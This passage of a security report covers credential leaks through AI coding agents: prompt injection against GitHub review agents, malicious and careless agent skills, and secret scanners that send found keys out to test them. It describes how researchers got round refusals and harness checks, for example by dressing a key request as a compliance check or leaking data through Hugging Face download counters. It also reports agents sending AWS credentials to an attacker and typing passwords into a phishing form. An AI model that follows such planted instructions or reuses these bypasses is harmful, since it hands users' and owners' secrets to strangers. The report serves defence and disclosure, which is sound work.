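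The security company Aikido had already warned publicly, in December 2025, about the risk from several vendors' agents that read issues and pull requests. The Decoder's *AI agents in GitHub and GitLab workflows create new enterprise security risks* reports Aikido's claim that its tests found the risk in at least five Fortune 500 companies. A maintainer could have learned from this that such workflows were risky, but not which version of which action to replace.

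### Microsoft finds another way to the same key

Anthropic's code change blocked the command that Guan had used to list running programs and their environment variables. Guan pointed out that another ordinary command would reveal the same information. He argued that maintainers should allow only the few tools an agent needs, because a list of forbidden commands will always miss some.

Two weeks after his post, Microsoft reported a closely related gap in Claude Code Action, Anthropic's more general agent for GitHub. Anthropic had sandboxed the tool that runs commands and removed the secrets from its environment. But the tool that reads files ran without a sandbox in the agent's main process, which held the Anthropic API key in its environment variables. On Linux, a program can read its own environment variables as though they were a file, so the model could still get the key with the file-reading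 tool.

Microsoft showed this in a laboratory workflow that users without write access could start. Allowing those users to start a workflow automatically turns on the removal of secrets. The model would probably refuse to publish an obvious key, and GitHub hides secrets whose format it recognises. The researchers got past both obstacles by presenting the request as a compliance check and having the model change the key slightly before printing it. On 5 May 2026, six days after the report, Anthropic released a fix that stops the file-reading tool from opening the sensitive system files.

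Microsoft's researchers first had an AI model probe the running agent for an hour, but it found nothing useful. They found the gap only after they gave the model the agent's code and directed its search themselves.

Guan and Microsoft leaked keys as demonstrations, and neither describes a criminal stealing a key this way. Microsoft did see real attempts at prompt injection in public repositories that use AI workflows from several vendors. In its most detailed example, the attacker disguised an issue as a feature request and used it to tell an agent to add malicious code to a documentation website. The code would have stolen visitors' login sessions rather than a key. The repository was a copy of a well-known project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it to test which instructions worked.

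### Novee's tests on the vendors' own repositories

Elad Meged, who builds penetration-testing agents at Novee Security, tested the agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran on their own public repositories, using the default configurations. The vendors therefore could not blame the results on a customer's badly configured workflow, as they could with the earlier findings. Meged first described the results in late July 2026 and presented the full attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August.

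Anthropic used Claude Code Action to sort incoming issues in its own repository, which gave strangers' text to an agent that held a token. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, describes three rounds of attacks. In the first, Anthropic's harness ran 23 checks on each command, but the checks treated one option of a permitted command as harmless text when it named a program to run, so Meged could run code of his choice. Anthropic then removed the agent's access to the command line, but Meged got secrets out through read commands that the harness approved automatically.

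In the last round, Meged used Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the official record of the flaw, Claude Code approved every address on that site in advance, including pages controlled by an attacker. SC Media reports that the agent's requests to such a page carried the stolen data in encoded form. Meged read the data from the site's public download counters, so the agent never contacted a server he owned. An allowlist that approves a whole site has this weakness whenever strangers can publish there.

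Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163, and this time the flaw received a CVE. Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* lists a severity score of 9.1 (critical) on one version of the industry's scale and 6.0 (medium) on a newer version. A team that patches critical flaws first might fix this one at once or leave it for weeks, depending on which score its software displays.

OpenAI's workflow ran its Codex agent in two passes that shared a folder. In the first pass, an attacker could get the agent to write instructions into AGENTS.md, a file Codex reads for guidance about a project. The second pass had greater privileges and loaded the file as trusted. OpenAI has since split the workflow into isolated jobs. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, adds that OpenAI now documents the file as untrusted input, and that Novee's researchers think other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable.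 The published accounts of this case describe a hijacked agent but do not name a secret that it leaked.

### When two safe decisions publish a secret

Meged thinks prompt injection was only the way in. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he locates the flaws in the harness, which judges something safe at one point and then relies on that judgment elsewhere. For example, a harness approves a command because the command only reads a file, then posts the output as a comment because posting comments is a review agent's job. "Neither decision is wrong alone," he says, but together they make the file's contents public.

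His account also fits the earlier cases and explains why repairs kept failing at Anthropic. GitHub let the Copilot agent run diagnostic commands and upload its work, and had good reason to allow each, but the two abilities together let the tokens leak. At Anthropic, each patch closed one path, and Meged, who does not call the patches careless, says each one showed him where to look next.

Meged proposes that software check a result again at the point of use, instead of trusting an earlier label such as "read-only". This is sound advice, but developers would have to find every place where one part of the harness passes something to another, and three large companies had missed some. His evidence comes from one researcher's successful attacks, and the published accounts don't include the number of failed attempts. It therefore shows that the same mistake occurred at three vendors, but not how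 hard the mistake was to exploit.

He also criticizes how vendors pay for such reports, although he says Anthropic treated him well. A bounty rewards one bug and implies that the matter is closed once the company has patched it. When the same person reports several routes through the same part of the design, the payments can hide the need to change the design. Guan's $100 for a flaw rated 9.4 suggests a different problem, since a less patient researcher might not have continued.

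### Google's advisory

Meged credits Google with treating its flaw as a problem of trust in the whole design. Google published its advisory on 24 April 2026, nine days after Guan's post, and rated the flaw 10.0, the maximum severity. The advisory, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026), credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security and covers two weaknesses in Gemini CLI when it runs with no one present to answer questions.

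The first concerned the agent's working folder. On a developer's own computer, Gemini CLI asked whether to trust a folder before loading settings from it, but in an automated workflow it trusted the folder without asking. If the folder held a stranger's pull request, the stranger could include settings that made the runner execute their code.

The second weakness affected a mode in which the agent approves its own tool calls. In this mode, Gemini CLI ignored the details of a maintainer's list of permitted commands and allowed any command, even if the list contained only a single harmless one. Google recommended a strict list to maintainers who used the agent to sort issues from the public, but the list did not protect those who followed this advice.

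Version 0.39.1 enforces the list and no longer trusts folders automatically. Google accepted that the change would break some existing workflows and warned that others might fail silently. Most users of the GitHub action receive new versions by default, but those who pinned an older version have to update it themselves, according to the advisory. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-12537.

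After updating, maintainers whose workflows stopped loading their settings still have to mark the folder as trusted again. Google tells those who handle only trusted input to do this directly, and those who handle text from strangers to follow its hardening guide first. A hurried maintainer could skip the guide and set the same variable, which would get the workflow running again but leave it as exposed to a stranger's settings as before.

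### Separate the reading from the publishing

Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two, under which an agent in a workflow should never have all three of these: untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The agents that Guan tested had all three. A review agent for public contributions has to read untrusted text and report its findings, so the secrets are the best thing to remove.

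Most of these credentials are easy to remove. An agent that comments on code does not need the token for publishing packages or the password to a cloud account, so maintainers can keep those in other workflows. The model key is harder to remove because the agent cannot run without it, but another program can hold the key and forward the agent's requests to the model provider. That program should run on a separate machine, or behind isolation that the agent's commands cannot cross, because the Copilot agent's commands found tokens in neighbouring processes.

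A token that has to stay should have few permissions and expire soon. GitHub creates a new token for each job and cancels it when the job ends, so a copy left in a comment stops working then. An API key for a model usually works until someone revokes it. Permissions matter at least as much as lifetime, because an attacker who is watching the page can use a token within seconds. On a public repository, a token that can only read code gives an attacker almost nothing that isn't already public. Microsoft also advises setting up alerts at the provider for unfamiliar addresses or sudden traffic, and using a separate key for each workflow. With separate keys, the owner can revoke a stolen one without stopping every other agent.

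Maintainers can then divide the work into two jobs. The first reads the pull request and runs the agent, with no write access and no access to secrets. It passes its findings as plain data to a second job, which can post comments but runs no model. The jobs should not share a folder, or maintainers could repeat OpenAI's mistake. The second job also has to treat the findings as text to display, never as settings or instructions.

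Under this arrangement, a stranger can still trick the first agent, and the second job will post whatever that agent writes. The comment might be false or offensive, and the agent might approve a change it should have rejected, so a person still has to decide what to merge. But the comment cannot contain a key that the first job never had. If the first job does keep a key, free text could reveal it, so the second job should accept only fixed fields, such as a line number and a type of flaw from a set list. This restriction would make reviews much less useful.

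New workflows don't protect keys that have already leaked. Guan suggests that Copilot users check old issues they assigned to the agent for hidden text. Teams that let any of these agents read strangers' text while the agents had access to secrets should check the logs as well as the comments. They should replace the keys even if they find nothing, because an attacker may have deleted the comment.

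## Add-on skills that expose credentials

Strangers' text reached the GitHub review agents through pull requests and issues. A skill also gives an agent text written by someone else, but the user installs it on purpose, and it often includes code.

### What a skill contains and what it can reach

In the open Agent Skills format, a skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and instructions for a task. The folder can also contain reference documents, templates and scripts, and the instructions may direct the agent to run the scripts.

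Security firms publish skills for security work. Trail of Bits' *Audit Prep Assistant* helps a team set goals for a coming security review, run analysis tools and write documentation, so an assessor who installs it gets an experienced firm's checklist for free. The stated purpose of the firm's second-opinion skill is to have OpenAI's and Google's models review the code, so an assessor whose client has approved only Anthropic would need to ask again before using it.

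*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that skills run on the user's machine with the user's full privileges. A script that formats a report can therefore read any environment variables, configuration files and cloud logins that the user can. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, most installations set no separate limits for each skill.

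SKILL.md can include a list called allowed-tools, whose effect depends on the harness. According to Veryfront, which makes software for running agents, the format defines it as the tools the agent may use without asking, not the only tools it may use. The list can therefore remove an approval step. Veryfront records the list but does not enforce it. Docker's agent software can use it to restrict the tools of a skill that runs as a separate helper agent.

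### How the researchers tested 17,022 skills

In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often skills expose credentials. They studied a random tenth (17,022) of the 170,226 current and past skills that SkillsMP, a large skill marketplace, listed on 12 February 2026.

They counted any exposure of a credential as a leak if the skill neither declares the recipient or channel nor needs it for its stated purpose. A weather skill can therefore send its key to the weather service without leaking it, but also printing the key would be a leak.

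A keyword search found no sign of credentials in 8,343 skills. Closer analysis of the instructions and code in the remaining skills left 3,156 candidates. The researchers ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated container and supplied fake credentials through environment variables, configuration files and command arguments. Each fake credential contained a marker unique to that skill, so the researchers could trace any marker found in network traffic, a file or printed output to the skill that exposed it.

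The researchers ran each candidate skill three times on an ordinary task and three times on material with a planted instruction, such as a web page containing an instruction to reveal the key. A skill went on to the last stage if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or one run with a planted instruction. Three of the researchers then compared the documentation of the remaining 1,427 skills with what the skills had done. They judged 83 malicious, 437 careless and 907 harmless, the last group because those skills had declared the transmission and needed it.

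The 520 affected skills make up 3.1% of the sample, which suggests about 5,200 in the whole marketplace. They contained 1,708 separate issues, which the researchers sorted into ten patterns.

| Pattern | What it covers | Kind | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information exposure | Credentials in debug output, logs and replies from services | Careless | 1,007 |
| Hardcoded credentials | Credentials written into code, documentation or settings | Careless | 249 |
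| Insecure storage | Credentials passed in command arguments or web addresses | Careless | 110 |
| Artifact leakage | Credentials left in temporary files, caches or command history | Careless | 5 |
| Remote exploitation | Backdoors through which an attacker runs commands | Malicious | 176 |
| Defense evasion | Code in disguised form | Malicious | 116 |
| Credential compromise | Theft of keys from the machine, or by deceiving the user | Malicious | 28 |
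| Data exfiltration | Keyloggers and hidden uploads | Malicious | 12 |
| Resource hijacking | Cryptocurrency mining | Malicious | 4 |
| Persistence | Lasting access to the machine | Malicious | 1 |

Debug logging accounts for 1,007 of the 1,371 careless issues (73.5%), or 59% of all 1,708 issues. The total of 1,708 is a loose measure of leaked credentials because it includes harmful code, such as cryptocurrency miners, that doesn't necessarily expose any.

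### One forgotten line of debugging

Suppose an assessor installs a skill that checks whether a client's cloud storage is open to the public. Its script takes the cloud key from an environment variable, logs in and lists the folders. The model doesn't need the key and has not seen it so far. But the skill's developer added a line that prints the key while fixing a login problem, and forgot to remove it.

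That line did no harm when it printed the key only to the developer's own screen. When an agent runs the script, the harness includes the printed key, along with the list of folders, in its next request to the model provider.

Chen and colleagues found a real skill for Google Workspace that printed two login tokens in this way. One was a refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. The provider would receive both tokens even without an attacker. An outsider would need to do something more, such as plant an instruction that gets the agent to repeat the tokens. The researchers confirmed in their sandbox that this worked.

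The developer can fix the script by deleting one line, or by printing only that the login succeeded. A harness can also filter printed output before adding it to the context. In *SlotGuard*, Xia and Park (2026) tested a local filter that replaces secrets with realistic fakes, and none of 852 planted credentials got past it. Their test used controlled transcripts, so the filter may miss some in real sessions.

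### A second count on another marketplace

In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for the same fault in all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, another marketplace, and concluded that such leaks are rare. Their software flagged 2,511 skills in which a secret might reach printed output, including 433 with signs of a credential near the line that prints. They read all 433 and found 22 that printed a real secret. Many of the others printed something harmless, such as a credential's name or a masked credential. From a sample of the remaining flagged skills, they estimated about 125 more leaks.

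Together, these make up about 0.3% of ClawHub's skills, compared with 2.1% (352 skills) in the SkillsMP sample. Part of the gap probably comes from the methods. For the ClawHub count, Li and colleagues read code without running it, so they missed secrets that appear only at run time. The SkillsMP tests also included hostile input, and 237 of the 437 careless skills met the threshold for a leak only in those runs.

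If an assessor installed 30 skills at random, the chance that at least one prints a credential would be about 47% at the SkillsMP rate and 9% at the ClawHub rate. The 73.5% figure can't be used to calculate either chance, because it describes only how the careless issues divide among the four patterns.

### Why the instructions and the code belong together

According to Chen and colleagues, 397 of the 520 cases (76.3%) required reading both the written instructions and the code. The code alone was enough in 107 cases, and the instructions alone were enough in 16.

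One malicious skill offered weather forecasts. Its instructions looked ordinary, but its script read the user's credential file and sent the contents to a web address. Many legitimate skills also read a credential and send it somewhere to log in. A reviewer can't tell that this skill has no reason to open the file without knowing that it is only meant to fetch forecasts.

Scanners also often flag harmless skills. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined false alarms from skill scanners and found that access to credentials or other local data caused 36% of the findings it analysed. One phone-call skill triggered an alarm by sending its API key to the company that had issued it.

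The 76.3% figure follows partly from the definition of a leak, which depends on what a skill declares. Searching the code is still useful. In the SkillsMP study, code analysis alone picked out 2,847 of the 3,156 candidates, and the researchers needed the instructions mainly to judge them.

A skill's instructions can also expose secrets, even when its scripts have no faults. Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) reports that 283 of the 3,984 skills then on ClawHub, or 7.1%, directed agents to handle secrets unsafely. An email skill had the agent save its API key to memory and give the user a web address containing the key. Another skill, prompt-log, exports transcripts of coding sessions without removing secrets. If an assessor used it to document a test, every password the agent had found could end up in one easily shared file.

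Snyk's rate is higher than the 3.1% on SkillsMP, and the definitions may explain some of the difference. Snyk objects to any key that passes through the model, whereas the SkillsMP study accepts a use that the skill declares and needs. Snyk also sells the scanner that produced its count. According to Tessl (2026), a company that worked with Snyk on scanning skills, a skill written by a Snyk developer exposed production credentials to a coding agent.

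### Copies that keep the secret

After the researchers reported the hardcoded credentials, the owners of 107 repositories removed them, but they remained in more than 50 independent forks. The researchers also report that developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases, which does not quite agree with all 107 owners having removed the credentials. Because a fork does not receive the original's later changes unless its owner fetches them, and that owner may not know there was anything to remove, only rotating the credentials makes those copies harmless.

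Skills are often copied. On ClawHub, Li and colleagues found 2,538 groups of nearly identical skills, about a fifth of which included skills by different authors. Names don't reliably identify these copies. Chen and colleagues traced one malicious program to 330 files in 70 repositories, where it appeared under 15 skill names. An assessor who checks only whether a marketplace has banned a skill's name could install the same code under another name, so comparing the contents of the files is safer.

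### Careless and malicious skills

A carelessly written skill usually sends the key to the model provider or leaves it where other people can find it. The skill's author can publish a fix, and the user can rotate the key and keep using the skill. A malicious skill may send the key to an attacker or give the attacker control of the machine, so besides rotating the key, the user has to remove the skill and find out what else it did, preferably before typing a new password on that machine. SkillsMP removed all 83 skills that the researchers judged malicious.

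Researchers can disagree about whether a skill is intended to do harm. Yang and colleagues reviewed 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had labelled malicious. They confirmed only 95, judged 34 benign, and excluded the rest as risky or of uncertain intent. Several of the researchers who applied the original labels also worked on the credential study, so its count of 83 might shrink under a similar review.

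*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) treats malicious intent and excessive access as separate properties, because an honest skill can still have more access than is safe. An assessor therefore needs to check for both. A scanner that looks only for malice may pass a skill that prints keys. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) found that the early filters in two scanners labelled many unsafe skills as safe, including insecurely written ones that showed no obvious sign of malice.

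### What the sandbox could not show

Chen and colleagues did not measure how often leaks harmed anyone. They used fake credentials in their runtime tests, and they report no stolen accounts, no losses and no attempt to check whether the real hardcoded keys still worked. They also counted skills rather than users, so a skill that nobody had installed counted as much as one that thousands of people used every day.

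The researchers describe 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) as exploitable during normal execution. But they also classify 237 skills as leaking reliably only when the sandbox gave them hostile text, so at most 283 leaked in two or more of the three ordinary runs. The 466 is better read as the number of skills that could leak at run time under some condition in the tests.

The researchers also link hardcoded secrets to AI coding tools, because the change history showed signs of AI assistance in about 72% of those cases. They don't give the share for skills without hardcoded secrets, so the 72% could just reflect how many skill authors use AI assistants.

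Other limits probably caused the study to miss some leaks. Its code analysis did not follow a secret from one variable to another, and a two-minute test may never reach the faulty part of a script.

### Checks before a skill enters an assessment

A marketplace listing is little assurance that a skill is safe. According to Yang and colleagues, SkillsMP runs no scanner, while one of ClawHub's scanners advises against installing 45.8% of the skills there. The best scanner they tested missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of benign ones. If 83 in 17,022 skills are malicious, as in the SkillsMP sample, a scanner with those error rates would flag about 670 of every 10,000 skills, of which only about 45 would be malicious. An assessor can use a scanner to decide what to read first, but someone still has to read the skill.

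1. Read SKILL.md and the scripts together. For each credential, note where the skill gets it and whether it goes into printed output, a saved file, a command or a network request.
2. Look for real credentials in the files. If there are any, reject that version and tell the author.
3. Treat a request to install another program first as a warning sign. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a fake prerequisite of this kind in 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. Honest skills need other software too, so get it from its official source instead of running the command in the skill.
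4. List every outside service that will receive data, and check that the client has approved each one.
5. Keep a copy of the version that passed, and review updates before installing them. In the six months after the ClawHub snapshot, 43% of all skills released a new version, according to Li and colleagues.
6. Set limits in the harness, and give the skill only the credentials its task requires. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) found that penetration-testing agents, like the GitHub review agents, can run commands without access to the model provider's key.

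Reading a skill will not catch every leak. In five of the six leaks that Li and colleagues found in their sample of less obvious cases, the skill read the secret in a different function or file from the one that printed it. An assessor should therefore also run the skill on an isolated machine with fake credentials, then search the printed output, saved files and network traffic for them. The test should include an ordinary task and one with a planted instruction.

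The SkillsMP study tested supplied secrets by placing fake credentials where a skill would expect to find its own. An assessment skill also handles secrets it discovers, and may print a client's password when it reports a finding. To test for that, the assessor can hide a fake password in a sample project, have the skill review the project, and check whether the password appears in the text that the harness would send to the provider.

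## Scanners that send a found key out to test it

A secret scanner has to find real secrets that nobody has listed, whereas an assessor who plants a fake password knows which string to search for. Many scanners then try to log in with each secret they find to see whether it still works. This sends the secret to an outside party, which is not always the company that issued it.

### How a scanner picks out a likely key

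Scanners work from rules. MongoDB, the database company that develops the open-source scanner Kingfisher, gives a sample rule that matches the name of a key, then a colon or equals sign, then 32 letters or digits. It also requires a randomness score of at least 3.5.

The score is the string's Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each distinct character's share of the string. MongoDB's example key scores about 4.7. "Password" written four times in lowercase is also 32 characters long but scores only 2.75, so the rule rejects it.

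A string of *n* characters can't score more than log₂ *n*, which is 3.46 for 11 characters. A scanner that applied this threshold to ordinary passwords would therefore miss every one shorter than 12 characters, however well chosen. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but also many ordinary words. This is probably part of why Gitleaks and TruffleHog missed so many passwords in Claude Code's settings files.

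Kingfisher also parses the source code and verifies checksums, according to MongoDB's *Kingfisher*. Some issuers calculate a few characters of each key from the rest, so software can recognise a made-up key. These tests run on the assessor's own machine without contacting anyone. They can show that a string is a well-formed key, but not whether the owner has cancelled it.

Knowing which keys work is important to a team with thousands of findings. In *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets*, Leon recalls that scanners in 2019 relied on patterns and randomness, and that scanning a large organisation produced far more false alarms than real keys. His company, Truffle Security, makes TruffleHog, which tests the keys it finds.

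### One live check

Leon's example is a key for Doppler, a service that stores secrets for other programs.

1. TruffleHog finds a string in the format of a Doppler key.
2. It sends Doppler a request for the user's basic profile and includes the key, as any program logging in would.
3. Doppler returns the profile if the key works and refuses if it doesn't.
4. TruffleHog marks the finding as verified or unverified.

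Truffle Security chose this request because it reads a profile and changes nothing. The networking company Tailscale provides an address that is solely for such checks and returns as little data as possible. A database password needs a fuller test, in which the scanner assembles the connection details, connects to the database and may have to retry with different encryption settings. In the earlier example, the scanner would log in to the customer database on a production system.

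The service's reply can be hard to interpret. Zenscrape, a web-data service, returns an error when a customer has used up its allowance, even if the key is valid. The payment company Braintree reports success for almost every request, so the scanner has to read the body of the reply to find out whether the key was accepted. If the network fails, the scanner learns nothing about the key.

Kingfisher can group keys it couldn't test with keys that were rejected. According to MongoDB's *Usage Guide*, its count of failed checks includes timeouts as well as rejected keys. To test an AWS key, Kingfisher needs both the secret and a separate key ID. If it finds only the secret, it skips the check but still labels the finding "Inactive Credential", with the reason on the next line. An agent told to repair only active secrets could therefore miss an untested key that still works. AppSec Santa, a review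 site, counts 942 detection rules in Kingfisher, of which only 484 have a live check.

### Who receives the key

| Recipient | What it receives | What it can log | When the check exceeds the client's permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company that issued the key | A key it normally knows already | The time, the tester's network address, the account and the request | The key belongs to someone else, or the client agreed only to a code review |
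| An address taken from the scanned code | Whatever the scanner sends there, which may include the key | The key and the tester's network address | Nobody has confirmed who runs the server |
| The scanner vendor's server | Any key that a hosted scanner reads or tests | The key, where it was found and the result | The client has not approved the vendor |
| An unrelated online tool | Everything the user pastes or uploads | The full text, for as long as the operator likes | The client has not approved the tool |

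MongoDB's *Introducing Kingfisher* (2025) promises that because the scanner runs on the user's own infrastructure, "discovered secrets never leave the environment". The same post explains that Kingfisher tests secrets against cloud services and other external systems. The promise is accurate about MongoDB, which does not receive the keys, but a live check of an AWS key sends AWS proof that the sender has the key, and a check of a simple token sends the whole token to the outside service.

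The issuer is usually the least worrying recipient because it created the key, but a scanner can pick the wrong issuer. Many companies run GitLab on their own servers, which issue their own tokens. MongoDB's *Platform Integrations* explains that Kingfisher tests such tokens on the company's server only if the user supplies the server's address. Otherwise it tests them at gitlab.com, so GitLab the company receives a token for a server it does not run. GitLab would not know which server the token opens, which limits the damage. The client is also likely to get a wrong result, because gitlab.com will reject a token that works on the internal server.

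Kingfisher sometimes builds the address for a check from text in the scanned files, such as a domain name beside the key. If a stranger wrote both the key and the domain name, they already have the key and learn little more than when and from where somebody scanned the file. An outdated file written by the company itself may be more dangerous. If the company let the domain lapse and someone else bought it, the scanner could send the new owner a key that still works elsewhere. Kingfisher blocks checks that would reach private network addresses, but this doesn't prevent the leak because the new owner's server has a public address.

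Private addresses need protection because a stranger could put a made-up database login in a file and point it at a machine inside the tester's network. MongoDB's *Kingfisher v1.91.0* blocked web requests to private addresses, but database checks could still reach most of them. According to *Kingfisher v2.0.0*, which closed that gap, the scan report could previously reveal which internal machines were reachable. If an agent posted such a report as a public comment, the stranger could read it.

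GitHub already hosts the code it scans, so it learns little new from a scan. When it finds a partner company's key in public code, it sends the match to that company, which may then revoke the key, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program*. GitHub does not show these findings in the repository's alerts, according to its *Secret scanning* page, so the repository's owner might first notice a problem when a program stops working. That disruption is still better than leaving a published key active. In private repositories, GitHub alerts the administrators and the person who committed the secret.

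### When the client has not agreed to a login

Kingfisher tests the keys it finds unless the user turns the checks off. Compass Security's *Secrets verification* describes a similar default in Pipeleek, which searches build logs and tries the credentials it finds. A client who lets an assessor read its code may not have agreed to let the assessor log in with the keys in it, and the client cannot agree on behalf of a supplier whose key is there.

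A scanner may log in only a few times. MongoDB reports that Kingfisher needed only 17 web requests to check its findings in GitLab's own very large repository. But one request is enough to set off an alarm. A sample report in Truffle Security's documentation shows a verified AWS key whose user name begins with "canarytokens.com", a service that creates decoy keys and alerts their owner when somebody uses one. A client's security team could spend an evening investigating the assessor's scanner as a suspected intruder.

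Besides checking whether a key works, Kingfisher can use it to log in to a cloud account and list the files and machines it can reach and the permissions the key grants. MongoDB tells users to do this only when they have authority to inspect the account. Another command revokes a key. This helps an owner respond to a leak, but an agent that ran the command during an assessment could take a production service offline.

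Permission can also become outdated as the software changes. Once an owner has enabled GitHub's live checks, GitHub applies them to newly supported types of key without asking again. GitHub's *Secret scanning adds validators for MongoDB, Meta, and Microsoft Azure* (2025) announced checks for MongoDB cloud database connection strings that contain login details. Another option collects whatever information the issuer shares about a secret's owner. According to GitHub's *About validity checks*, GitHub would start enabling this option automatically on 18 February 2026. An organisation that approved these checks early in 2025 should review the settings.

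An assessor can limit live checks to the types of key the client has approved. Truffle Security's *Detector-specific verification* describes settings that allow or forbid these checks for each type of key when TruffleHog runs locally. For example, the assessor could test the client's AWS keys but not a payment supplier's keys.

### No check, or a check inside the client's network

The simplest alternative is to treat every plausible key as active and give the list to the owner. Nothing leaves the assessment environment. The owner may waste time on inactive keys, but can often look up a key's status in its own account without using the key. This is probably the best choice for a repository with ten findings, but an owner with ten thousand needs a way to decide which to deal with first.

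If a client's own server issued a key, a scanner inside the client's network can test it without sending it to anyone outside. GitGuardian's *Custom host validity checks* describes a setting that sends checks to a customer's own server, such as a self-hosted copy of Confluence. But if GitGuardian hosts the scanner, it has already received the key.

Kingfisher needs two settings for this, one that gives the server's address and one that permits connections to private addresses. The second turns off protection against planted addresses for the whole scan, so MongoDB recommends it only for trusted content. An assessor reviewing a stranger's code could first scan without live checks, then pick out the client's own tokens and test only those.

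For keys issued by outside companies, it makes little difference where the scanner runs. Testing an AWS key sends it to AWS whether the request comes from the client's office or the assessor's laptop. The request from the office may be less likely to trigger an alert because its address is familiar to AWS.

### A lookup with five characters of a hash

A lookup service instead checks whether a secret already appears in a collection of known leaks. A hash lets it do this without receiving the secret. A hash is a fixed-length string calculated from a text. It is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse, except by guessing the text.

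The tester's computer hashes the secret and sends only the first five characters of the hash. The service returns every hash in its collection that begins with those five characters, and the tester's computer looks for a full match. Each hexadecimal character has 16 possible values, so the first five divide all hashes into 16⁵ = 1,048,576 groups.

Suppose the collection had 28,649,024 entries, the number of new secrets GitGuardian counted on public GitHub in 2025. Each group would contain about 27 hashes on average. The service would not learn whether the tester's secret was among them, or which one it was. Nearly every group would contain at least one hash, so a match on five characters alone would not show that the secret was in the collection.

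How much the five characters reveal depends on the secret. A random 32-character key made of digits and upper- and lowercase letters has 62³² possible values, or about 2¹⁹⁰. Knowing the group still leaves about 2¹⁷⁰, far too many to try. A password a person made up is much easier to guess. If it is on a list of 10 million common passwords, the operator can hash the list and keep only the passwords whose hashes are in the right group, which leaves about 10. An operator who also knew where the password was used could try all 10 in a minute.

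The lookup therefore works well for API keys and poorly for the human-made passwords that scanners already struggle to recognise. A negative result also does not show whether a key works, since a key in a private repository may be active without having leaked. Before relying on such a service, an assessor can run it with a fake secret and inspect the outgoing traffic to confirm that it sends only the opening characters.

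### Websites that test keys or tidy text

Some people test a key by pasting it into a website. The security newsletter issue *Securing Vibe Coding, Finding Secrets "Oops Commits", Backdooring IDE Extensions*, from tl;dr sec, lists secrets-ninja, a tool that tests keys from the user's browser and, according to the newsletter, never collects or logs them. This design lets the key go straight from the browser to its issuer. But the user depends on the code the website delivers that day, and a changed version could send the key elsewhere. Running a reviewed copy locally avoids this risk.

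Formatting sites, which turn a dense block of data into indented lines, carry the same risk, though they don't look like security tools. One site may format the text in the browser while another sends it to a server, and the page can look the same either way. If the site also saves the text and creates a link for sharing, anyone who obtains or guesses the link can read it. A scanner's report often comes as long unbroken lines that people want to tidy, and it gathers the client's secrets in one place. Ordinary development software can format it without a website.

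### The scanner's report in the model's context

A scanner's report can also expose secrets, even when the scanner runs locally and makes no live checks. If an agent runs the scanner, the report goes to the model provider with the rest of the tool output. That single request can contain secrets from the whole repository and its history, even if the agent itself opened only a few files.

Truffle Security's sample report has a field called "Raw" for the text the scanner found. In the sample, it contains only an AWS key ID, which is useless without the matching secret. For a single-string token, the field would presumably contain everything an intruder needs. The live check adds the account number and user name to the report.

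Kingfisher has a shorter output format for language models that puts the summary first. MongoDB's guide explains how this saves space but does not mention masking keys, so a team should test the format with a fake key before giving an agent the results.

Masking replaces the value and keeps the rest of the finding. Betterleaks, another open-source scanner, has an option that does this, according to Context7, a collection of software documentation. The model still gets the type of key, the file and the line number, which is enough to plan a repair. But to make the repair, an agent will normally open that file, and the harness will then send the provider the value that the scanner masked.

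The file therefore needs masking too. Willison (2026), a software developer, added an option to one of his tools that lists the secrets it has matched, asks for confirmation and replaces each with REDACTED. It accounts for the different ways the same password may appear in a file, for example with an extra mark before a quotation mark. A local script could pass the scanner's raw findings to a tool like this and give the agent a cleaned copy of the project. The copy should leave out the Git history, because the agent could find the original values there.

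## Instructions to protect credentials, compared with a vault

A cleaned copy of a project keeps known secrets away from the model, but an agent still needs some working credentials, such as the login for the application it is testing. The owner can give these to the agent and instruct it to protect them, or put them in a vault and have trusted software add them to the agent's requests so that the agent never holds them.

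### Telling an agent to be careful

Claude Code reads instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, and a team can add a line there telling the agent not to read secrets. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls such a line "a preference, not enforcement", because other text in the model's context can lead it to disregard the line.

In a February 2026 test at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work but also told Claude to send the employee's AWS credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The company's model-based defences check for departures from what the user wants, but the user had entered this instruction. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would have stopped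 the leak.

Agents have also disclosed credentials that nobody asked for. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) asked an agent to fill in an inquiry form on the website of a made-up pie shop. The agent, which ran on a model without the usual safeguards, typed its email address, password, API key and GitHub token into the email field. Another agent handed over a token for a test Gmail account and then warned that the token should be revoked, much as NordLayer's assistant did. Kirk and Daly work for Okta, which sells identity and login products. They describe selected runs, so their tests don't show how often this happens.

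### Genuine and false logins in CredLeakBench

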